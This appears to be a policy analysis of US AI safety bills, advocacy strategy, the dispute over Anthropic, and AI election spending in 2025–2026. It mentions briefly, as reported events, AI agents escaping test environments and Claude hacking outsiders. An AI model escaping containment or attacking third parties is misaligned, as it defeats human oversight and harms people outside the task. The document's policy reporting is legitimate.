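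The Take It Down Act of May 2025 is the law that most clearly matches the recommendations. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The roadmap and the task force report had both raised concerns about harmful deepfakes. But Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had introduced the bill before the task force reported, and victims and Melania Trump campaigned for it, so it might well have passed without either document.

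The task force had a more visible effect on its own members. Four of them, Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, sponsored frontier AI bills in 2026. Some might have done so anyway, since leaders tend to appoint people who already care about a subject. Still, a group that briefed them in 2024 would have known four of the most important House members on AI policy two years later.

### The AI safety caucus

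On November 19, 2026, Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas founded the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), the caucus plans to develop and endorse safety bills, respond quickly to AI incidents, keep congressional offices informed, raise public awareness, and give members outside the relevant committees a part in writing AI policy.

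Whitesides told Politico that most other House groups focus on educating members or writing legislation within their own parties (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). He wants this caucus to refine bills and help bring them to the floor. The caucus cannot schedule a vote, but its endorsement could show House leaders that a bill has some support in both parties.

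After a serious incident, the AI safety caucus plans to have AI developers, technical experts and government officials brief members. It will also seek ties with outside experts, Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. The briefings favor companies and research institutes over campaigners, because a group that can explain how an AI agent got out of a test environment is more likely to be useful there than one that can mobilize protesters.

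Including its three co-chairs, the AI safety caucus had 21 Democrats and eight Republicans, three of whom represent Utah. News reports counted seven Republicans among 26 founding members because they left out the co-chairs. Eight Republicans is more than one would expect given the White House's position. But overriding a presidential veto in the next House will take about thirty Republicans, and the caucus would supply less than a third of them even if all eight returned in January and voted together.

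Membership is also a poor predictor of which rules a member will support. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna joined two years after asking California's governor to veto SB 1047. The sponsors of rival frontier AI bills are members too, so the caucus will probably have to choose between members' proposals, endorse several, or stay silent on the most important ones.

Other members have looked for different bipartisan venues. In September, Republican Russell Fry and Democrat Suhas Subramanyam were starting an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses. The caucus also wanted to work on a federal framework. Lieu privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A small policy group cannot keep up with all of these venues, and may do better to pick the one whose members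 sit on the committee that will handle its bill.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos had moved her to act. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act with two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", in an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

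The draft would have placed its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have had to report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. Employees who faced retaliation for reporting violations could have won back their jobs and twice their lost pay, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*.

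The draft was in some ways stricter than the state laws it would have replaced. Large developers would have faced an audit twice a year. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap the total at $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, presented the draft as making the leading state requirements national standards.

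AI safety groups objected mainly to the limits on the states. The three-year preemption covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office listed a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would override, and described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized".

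Brad Carson of ARI called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum. ARI had already begun an ad campaign in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to loss of control, but said it did too little to justify overriding the states.

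The disagreement was partly about time. If the sponsors were right about which rules companies needed, the whole country would have gained stronger audits than any state required. But if a new danger had appeared in the second year and Congress had done nothing, California could not have added a duty to deal with it. The groups had good reason to worry about that, because AI was improving quickly and Congress had rarely legislated on it.

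Industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner, which nevertheless called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

### The FRONTIER Act

The draft's six sponsors, led by Obernolte, spent seven weeks reworking the parts that dealt with the Commerce Department and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* called this fast for Congress on any subject. The sponsors said they had used feedback to narrow the preemption and improve the sections on audits and reporting. They did not say whose feedback led to the changes, so ARI cannot claim credit for them, but opposing the June draft evidently had not shut critics out of the process.

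Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive reports of serious incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes. But no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The bill would have given the government a clear power but might have ruled out improvised measures, such as the export controls the government had used against Anthropic in June.

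Some experts and advocates supported the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted to fix some flaws, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology, also supported it. Franklin, a Republican, said that the bill regulated only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spared startups, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported.

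### What safety groups asked of the Senate

In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The first two terms went further than most safety groups could have hoped a year earlier.

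On September 16, twenty organizations sent Senate leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026), with their minimum demands: mandatory safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. Most of the groups work on consumer protection, government reform or AI safety, and several are progressive, but the conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. The demand for a federal floor would have ruled out the Senate draft as Stan described it.

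Groups sometimes support bills that fall short of the minimum they have publicly demanded. Public Knowledge signed the letter and also supported the FRONTIER Act, which even in its revised form has no binding federal safety standards. The two positions can be consistent if the group treats the letter as an opening demand and the bill as the best text available. But a staffer who had read both could reasonably think that other signers might also settle for less.

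Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already introduced a stricter bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. Under the bill, the Energy Department would run a program to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control, and no company could deploy such a system without taking part. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not override state laws. In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." But Speaker Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the election.

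### Anthropic's draft

Politico published a bill in October that Anthropic had been circulating privately among lawmakers. It had no sponsor from either party. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would instead let the government act first and defend its decision afterward. In an emergency, Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous model in use during the court case.

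Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is under existing law. The critics Hashim cites include Alex Bores, whose congressional campaign had benefited from spending by the Anthropic-funded Public First network. Bores's criticism is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic's money buys agreement from its political allies. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was imprecise and would be rewritten.

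### The bills in December 2026

On the day the safety caucus began, Jacobs, Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The full SAFE draft followed on December 2. Around the same time, Democrat Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main terms | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
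| S. 2938, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department tests; no deployment without taking part | Does not override them |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Published safety plans, outside audits, incident reports | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The same six | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Blocks new state duties on frontier catastrophic risk |
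| Anthropic's draft, October | None | Government must go to court to block a model | Overrides some |
| FRONTIER Act, revised, November | Trahan (D) | Outside evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding safety standards | Lets states go further |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, power to block release | Lets states go further |
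| MONITOR Act, December | Schiff (D) | License required before release | Lets states go further |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three newest bills and the only bipartisan one. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. The testing body could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models harmed outsiders in ways no one intended. Writers who favor strict rules will rank such a bill highly, but its terms are clearly more demanding than those of the June draft, which had three times as many Republican sponsors.

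The number of parties backing a bill is a poor guide to how strong it is. The June draft, whose backers were evenly split between the parties, drew opposition from safety groups, while the revised FRONTIER Act, whose only formal sponsor is a Democrat, is the least prescriptive of the three newest bills. Bipartisan sponsorship shows that at least one member of each party accepts the text, but a policy group still has to read the bill to judge its strength.

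Sponsors' reasons for supporting a bill can matter more than their number. Among Republicans, Obernolte wanted national rules to replace a patchwork of state ones, while Maloy wanted room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A safety group that assumed every Republican would demand preemption of state laws might have given up those laws to gain a sponsor who wanted to keep them.

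Trahan's revision suggests that changing a bill to meet groups' requests can put bipartisan support at risk. Her new version lets states adopt stronger rules, as the 20 groups had asked, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. The two are still talking, so he may return, and neither has said publicly that state laws are the obstacle.

The SAFE AI Act has a different weakness, its slow timeline. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, they would take effect in December 2028, after the next presidential election. The White House is moving faster on one point, having given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

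None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any that don't will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers. The groups that endorsed or opposed the 2026 versions will have to decide again once they see the new texts, and Democrats will be choosing which bills get a hearing.

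## Should a policy group stay neutral and technical, or campaign openly?

Neutral groups seem better at getting expertise and trained people into both parties' offices, while open campaigners have done more to stop or change particular bills. One group can't easily do both, because an official who knows which bill a group wants will read its research with that in mind.

### Two ways of working

If researchers found that a new AI model could guide an amateur through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus, a neutral group would publish the test, explain its limits, and brief any office that asked. It might describe several options for Congress and what each would cost, but it would not tell members how to vote. Such a group may also train people who later take government jobs.

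An advocacy group turns the same finding into a bill. It looks for a sponsor, counts likely votes and brings voters to meet undecided members. It may also run an advertisement naming the company that built the model.

CSET, which says it does not advocate for policies, is near the neutral end. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, also mainly publish research and run fellowships, but their focus on advanced AI makes their concerns clearer to an official than CSET's.

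The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was near the open-campaigning end of the range. It wrote its own model bill, and its founders said in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* that they were explicit with policymakers that extinction risk was the reason for their ideas.

The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, mixes research with campaigning. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. The institute also backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. PauseAI, another backer, organizes protests and wants to halt development of the most powerful systems.

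How openly a group campaigns does not determine whether it favors a party. PauseAI can campaign loudly without preferring a party, and a research institute can quietly do all its work for one party.

### Green-Lowe's case for advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, CAIP's last executive director, argued in spring 2025 that donors should move money from research to advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate and thought the ratio was backwards. In his view, people already understood why AI companies had an incentive to release models too early, and changing that incentive took political effort. He suggested that a good advocate might be worth ten times as much as a good researcher, but did not show how he would measure this.

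Green-Lowe also counted 299 federal lobbyists for four companies: 126 for Amazon, 90 for Alphabet, 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. The total is a poor measure of influence over AI policy, since many lobbyists have several clients and spend most of their time on other subjects. Several lobbyists at one firm reportedly represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in the same year. Green-Lowe accepted the objection but made the narrower argument that with so many people watching Congress, someone would notice any serious AI bill, so safety groups could not avoid opposition by waiting quietly.

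He estimated that CAIP's proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. To show that this was cheap, he valued a human life at $1 million, which makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a billion deaths worth $1 trillion. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, but on his other numbers the law would break even with only about a one-in-a-million chance each year of preventing such a disaster. Nearly any safety bill would pass this test, so it cannot help a group choose between bills.

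Green-Lowe thought advocacy could be nonpartisan. He advised groups to endorse only bills with cosponsors from both parties and to check open letters for insults to either party. He also advised them to hire from whichever party they were short of, so that someone on staff could spot phrases that would annoy its members. He thought that about four hours of training per person would stop most staff from comparing AI to global warming or COVID at work.

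By his rule, safety advocates made a mistake in 2023 when they pushed for President Biden's executive order on AI, which no Republican had endorsed. Green-Lowe thought the gain was small, because a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and then release it anyway. The order also made it harder to pass the laws that advocates still needed. The order's defenders replied that Congress was unlikely to act soon, and that a company that has to report bad test results has a reason to avoid them.

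They had a point about Congress, which passed no such law. But Green-Lowe was right that Republican opposition to Biden's policies was weak enough to overcome, since by May 2026 Trump's officials were discussing government reviews of new models.

The cosponsor rule would now lead to some strange choices. A group following it could endorse the SAFE AI Act, which has a Republican sponsor, but not the milder revised version of the FRONTIER Act, which has only a Democratic sponsor. The group could also have endorsed the June 2026 draft that overrode state laws, which had three sponsors from each party, even though leading safety groups opposed it.

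### What happened to the Center for AI Policy

Thomas Larsen, Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus started CAIP in 2023 with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. Green-Lowe later took over from Larsen and spent 2024 building a team of ten. In 2025, he announced that the center had failed to get more money from its traditional donors and would close within 30 days unless others helped. He warned that closing would damage the center's relationships with Congress and make progress harder for later advocates.

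CAIP closed. It had made mistakes, including some in hiring, but its supporters also blamed funders for demanding stronger proof of success from advocates than from researchers. Some suspected that donors with investments in AI companies did not want to pay for a group that might slow those companies down. No one has shown that these investments affected the decision not to fund CAIP. Donors may have believed in advocacy but doubted that CAIP was the best group to do it.

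Green-Lowe was also arguing for his own group's funding. He wanted donors to double or triple the budget of every existing advocacy group, and he listed CAIP first. That is a reason to check his figures, but CAIP's closure does not prove them wrong. ARI, which began the same year as CAIP and also lobbied Congress, survived and became influential enough that members of Congress worried about its advertisements.

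CAIP was unlucky in its timing. Its main plan was to have a bill ready in case a crisis made Congress suddenly want one. The alarm over Claude Mythos came about a year after Green-Lowe's appeal, and members of both parties then wrote several bills that included outside audits and emergency powers. By then CAIP had no staff to offer them a draft.

### The case for staying neutral

The main reason to stay neutral is to keep officials' trust. The Horizon Institute placed fellows with senators from both parties, which would have been much harder if it had been running advertisements against one of those senators' bills. Green-Lowe answers that polite, well-trained advocates rarely offend anyone, but this addresses only part of the problem. A Republican senator's aide may find an advocate pleasant and still discount the group's next report because its last bill would have imposed obligations on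 a company in the senator's state.

Campaigners may also push for a law before anyone knows how to write it well. CAIP's model bill relied partly on the amount of computing used to train a model, a number that can go out of date within a few years. Green-Lowe proposed a government office to keep updating it. That could work, but the office would need the kind of technical research that he wanted donors to fund less.

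Green-Lowe had also argued that nearly any of the safety rules under discussion would be better than none. In 2026, many people who wanted strict rules disagreed about actual bills. ARI preferred no federal law to the June draft. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's leaked draft bill was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how much state law it would have overridden. When a bill includes concessions in return for safety rules, a group needs analysis to decide whether to support it.

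Tax law limits how far donors can follow Green-Lowe's advice. It restricts lobbying by charities, and private foundations generally pay a penalty tax on grants they earmark for lobbying. Some of the three-to-one imbalance may therefore come from the tax code rather than from a belief that research works better.

Within these limits, groups can divide the work. A research institute can publish a way to test models for dangerous abilities, and an advocacy group can put that test in a bill without asking the institute to endorse the bill. Officials will still want to know whether the same donor funds both groups.

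### Leicht's argument that neutrality wears out

Leicht thinks his argument about tailored messages also applies to neutral experts. In 2023, politicians wanted someone to explain AI to them, and safety experts could add policy advice to the explanation. His best example is Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, who met prominent safety advocates several times. Sunak's government later created an AI safety institute and hosted an international summit.

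According to Leicht, by early 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, and many associated AI safety with Biden's technology policy. Experts who offered neutral information now looked like advocates with a known position, and they would need allies and political leverage like any other advocates. Leicht thought they had little of either. Safety was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but Democrats had not made it a priority, and voters did not rank it among their main concerns.

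The record supports him on neutrality. GovAI and the model evaluator METR did technical work and endorsed no candidate, but Ted Cruz still raised questions about GovAI and foreign influence, and critics still attacked METR over its leader's politics and its donors' investments.

But technical expertise has regained some of its value because AI keeps changing. The alarm over Mythos and the House caucus's plan for expert briefings after incidents are signs of this. A politician who felt well informed about chatbots in 2025 may know very little about AI agents that escape from test environments.

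An evaluator can also earn trust through its findings, even if nobody believes what it says about itself. Mowshowitz noted that in October 2026, METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models, while agreeing that the risk was low. A group secretly working for Anthropic would have had good reason to keep such doubts private.

Leicht was too pessimistic about public and party support, although he did say that a serious incident could change the politics. In *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (September 2026) described a surge of public attention to AI risk after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Two months later, AI was an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. This also weakens Green-Lowe's point that well-funded groups might need three years to build a mass movement, since a resignation and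 several security failures drew more attention than any advocacy spending had.

Leicht had also warned safety groups against what he called poisoned wins, such as state laws and alliances with opponents of data centers, because the groups would share the blame for their allies' mistakes. The evidence so far is against him on state laws, since the June 2026 federal draft would have applied the leading state requirements nationally.

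### His criticism of the coalition against preemption

In a later essay, *The Flood*, Leicht says he liked that draft and thinks safety groups rejected it too quickly. He objects most to ARI's advertisements against the draft's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan. By his account, they ignored what the draft would do for safety and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

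Leicht believes the safety groups were betting that waiting would get them a better deal. They had also committed themselves to the broad alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium. Unions, child-safety groups and populists had no reason to give up state laws in exchange for rules on frontier AI, so safety groups could not accept that trade without losing these allies. Leicht worries that the movement's leaders will end up acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

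Leicht concedes that the June draft would probably have failed anyway. He worries more about politicians who care about catastrophic risk but disagree with the coalition about privacy, copyright or economic policy. After seeing what happened to Trahan, they may decide that proposing a compromise will lead to attack ads against them.

Waiting has brought better terms so far, as in Trahan's November revision, and the attack ads did not drive her away from the issue. But no one can count the members who considered a compromise and kept quiet, and the groups will have gained little if no bill passes.

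Leicht wants donors to fund many separate safety groups, each able to appeal to a different part of the electorate. A hawkish Republican could then support testing without associating with a union, and a left-wing populist could support it without associating with an AI company. Leicht accepts that these groups would sometimes fight each other and thinks the competition would improve their proposals.

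He expects much of the money to come from newly rich employees of AI companies, so officials may doubt that the groups are really separate. The plan would work better if each group published its donors' names from the start and could reject their policy advice.

### The November 2026 split over Anthropic

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and raised more than $81 billion, a record for a stock market debut. The day before, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had organized an attack on the company's reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first, and of using its safety image to attract investors and employees.

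*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes further complaints from CAIS. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, and CAIS said the company had also lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They included the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI, who want to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible. Joe Allen, who had covered technology for Steve Bannon's podcast, and Tim Estes, chairman of the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, also signed. Signers from the left included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the Democratic consultant Robert Creamer.

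This coalition was cross-partisan, but its members agreed only on their opinion of one company. They did not ask for a law, and Verdon and PauseAI could hardly have agreed on one. The statement's website lists no member of Congress and no one from ARI or CSET.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) said that CAIS had "joined a rare coalition", but six days later CAIS wrote in its newsletter that it had led the statement. The website listed CAIS email addresses, so the group's role was not secret, but an organizer gains nothing by calling itself a participant when critics are looking for astroturf.

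The Future of Life Institute was harsher. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on self-improvement. The institute pointed to Anthropic's stock market filing disclosing that Claude was writing over 90% of its own code. Yet Anthropic was not among the three companies that had failed the institute's safety index in July. Both judgments could be fair, since the index covers many safety practices and Tegmark was discussing one kind of research.

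In its defense, Anthropic says it has to be among the leading AI companies to influence the others. A spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company wanted a "race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the argument at greater length in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode that Mowshowitz reprinted. Calvin had listed nine actions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's warnings, including $500 billion in computing deals and a letter to Congress in which the company blamed a misconfiguration after Claude hacked outsiders. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and its leaked bill better. But he said its sacrifices for safety far outweighed Calvin's list, citing its support for SB 53, the delayed release of Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon and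 its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these were large sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had forced some of them.

Policy groups disagree about how to treat a developer that has backed a state safety law. If safety groups publicly attack it more harshly than its rivals, those rivals may conclude that cooperating brings no reward. The groups could also lose an ally with money, technical knowledge and access to Congress.

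Groups that favor pressure reply that a company with high stated ideals is the easiest to hold to its ideals. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that anyone who builds dangerous AI more safely than competitors would must do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He did not claim to know whether building it could be right in that case. Steven Adler, who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

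Criticizing Anthropic may also help a safety group's bipartisan credibility, because many Republicans suspect such groups of working for the company. The criticism is most convincing when the group risks losing money by making it. PauseAI had little to lose by signing the statement, but a group that hopes for donations from Anthropic's employees could lose a great deal. Even then, the criticism may help mostly with Republicans. The White House was already hostile to Anthropic, while Democrats who had benefited from the company's money might see the statement as an attack on a useful ally.

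On the day of the stock market debut, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, stood outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

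## What did spending on the 2026 elections do to groups' standing with each party?

Election spending in 2026 made AI groups harder for either party to ignore, but there is little sign that it made them more trusted. Leading the Future and Public First both supported Democrats and Republicans. Leading the Future also spent heavily against one Democrat, and Public First spent a smaller sum against one Republican. Most of the Republicans they supported in close races lost.

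### Where the money came from and where it went

Koltai found in federal filings that the super PAC Leading the Future received $125 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. By early November it had disclosed paying out about $52 million, including $20 million each to its Democratic and Republican arms.

Despite the equal transfers, the network's spending on races differed by party. By July, according to Citation Needed, it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans. Nearly all the opposition money went against Alex Bores, the New York legislator, so it is weak evidence of hostility to Democrats in general, though only Democrats had seen the network try to defeat one of their politicians.

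Public First, by contrast, had spent $15.6 million for Democrats and $4.7 million for Republicans by July. By the last filings before the election, its nonprofit, Public First Action, had given $15.4 million to the network's Democratic super PAC and $7.9 million to its Republican one.

The two large networks mostly avoided AI in their advertisements, but two smaller groups wanted to make it an election issue. Guardrails Alliance, the left-populist group, had raised $11.7 million by mid-October (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). It attacked candidates of both parties over their positions on AI. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, advertised against Republicans' record on AI in Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*).

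### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI election money range from under $50 million to more than $180 million, mainly because they count different things. The highest total comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which adds up what AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and politically active nonprofits. Much of that money never went into a federal race.

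Counts of independent expenditures (money spent for or against candidates without coordinating with them) are much lower. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $79 million, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. That fits *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which puts combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million, with about $170 million from crypto, leaving about $80 million for AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counted the two main networks' primary spending separately, and *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) used a June count by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money.

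| Total | What it counts | Up to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Gifts to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits, including Anthropic's | September | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Election week | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | End of the primaries | Sledge |
| $48 million | AI safety groups and individual donors only | Mid-October | Curi |
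| $43.3 million | AI super PACs' spending on congressional races | June | Michigan Public |

Adding up every committee's receipts would count some money twice, because the $20 million that Leading the Future passed to Think Big appears in both sets of accounts. Counts of independent expenditures leave out issue advertisements that nonprofits buy themselves, so a network's own total can be accurate and still be higher than a tracker's. Announced totals may also include promised money. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

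All these totals predate the reports that super PACs had to file by December 3, which cover donations and spending through November 23. Those reports should add more information about late donors than about late spending, because committees already had to disclose large expenditures within 24 hours in the last weeks of the campaign.

Leading the Future's two arms sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, so their filings do not show which consultants and advertisers did the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May, but the commission lacks the quorum to act. Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. A Campaign Legal Center lawyer suggested that the vendors may not want to be identified. If so, some political professionals already thought that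 working for an AI super PAC could hurt their standing with other clients.

### The Alex Bores primary

Bores was running for an open House seat in Manhattan, and NOTUS reported that Leading the Future opposed him because he had written one of the first state AI safety laws. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought both networks were also telling other politicians that they could expect attacks from Leading the Future if they pushed for AI rules without consulting the industry, and help from Public First if they led such a push.

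According to the blog of Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm, Leading the Future ran advertisements attacking Bores over his former employer Palantir's contracts with ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, supports Leading the Future. Public First answered that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. Both messages suited a Democratic primary, but a Republican aide could take offense at either, because the first treated work for immigration enforcement as a disgrace and the second used "right-wing" as an insult.

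Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores. Sledge's total for the two networks implies that Public First spent about $13 million supporting him, while Stan estimates $15 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million, which includes spending by other pro-safety super PACs.

Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another Democratic state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On election night Lasher told the two AI companies that funded the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". The seat therefore went to someone whose AI policy was much like Bores's and who had no obligation to either network.

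Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The super PAC did not celebrate Bores's loss, which Calvin took as a sign that it knew it was not responsible. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Bores said the spending had helped "to elevate the issue of AI." Kovacevich thought neither side got what it wanted, since Public First had hoped to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

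Calvin's explanation is plausible but hard to distinguish from a simpler one, that Public First spent well over $10 million making Bores better known. Lasher was also the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Leading the Future's silence proves little, because a group that had just learned how unpopular its money was would have good reason not to boast.

The attack does not seem to have worked well as a warning to others. Lasher promised to pursue the same agenda, and Democrats in Congress went on to write stricter AI bills. But it is impossible to know how many legislators decided to avoid AI after watching the race.

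Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco. Rogelberg described New York's primary as the only one up to late June in which both AI camps had fought over the same race, so Wiener had faced no comparable battle in California's primary three weeks earlier. His victory shows that writing AI safety laws need not end a career in a liberal city, but it is little evidence of how the same record would fare in a swing district.

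### The general election

Both networks mostly stayed out of close races in the fall. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and Public First had spent $1.1 million by October 26.

The table lists the larger sums AI groups spent on competitive races, including what they spent on the same candidates in primaries. The figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, except the South Carolina figure, which comes from Stan. The Alliance for a Better Future is the conservative group that wants tougher AI rules.

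| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's arms: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
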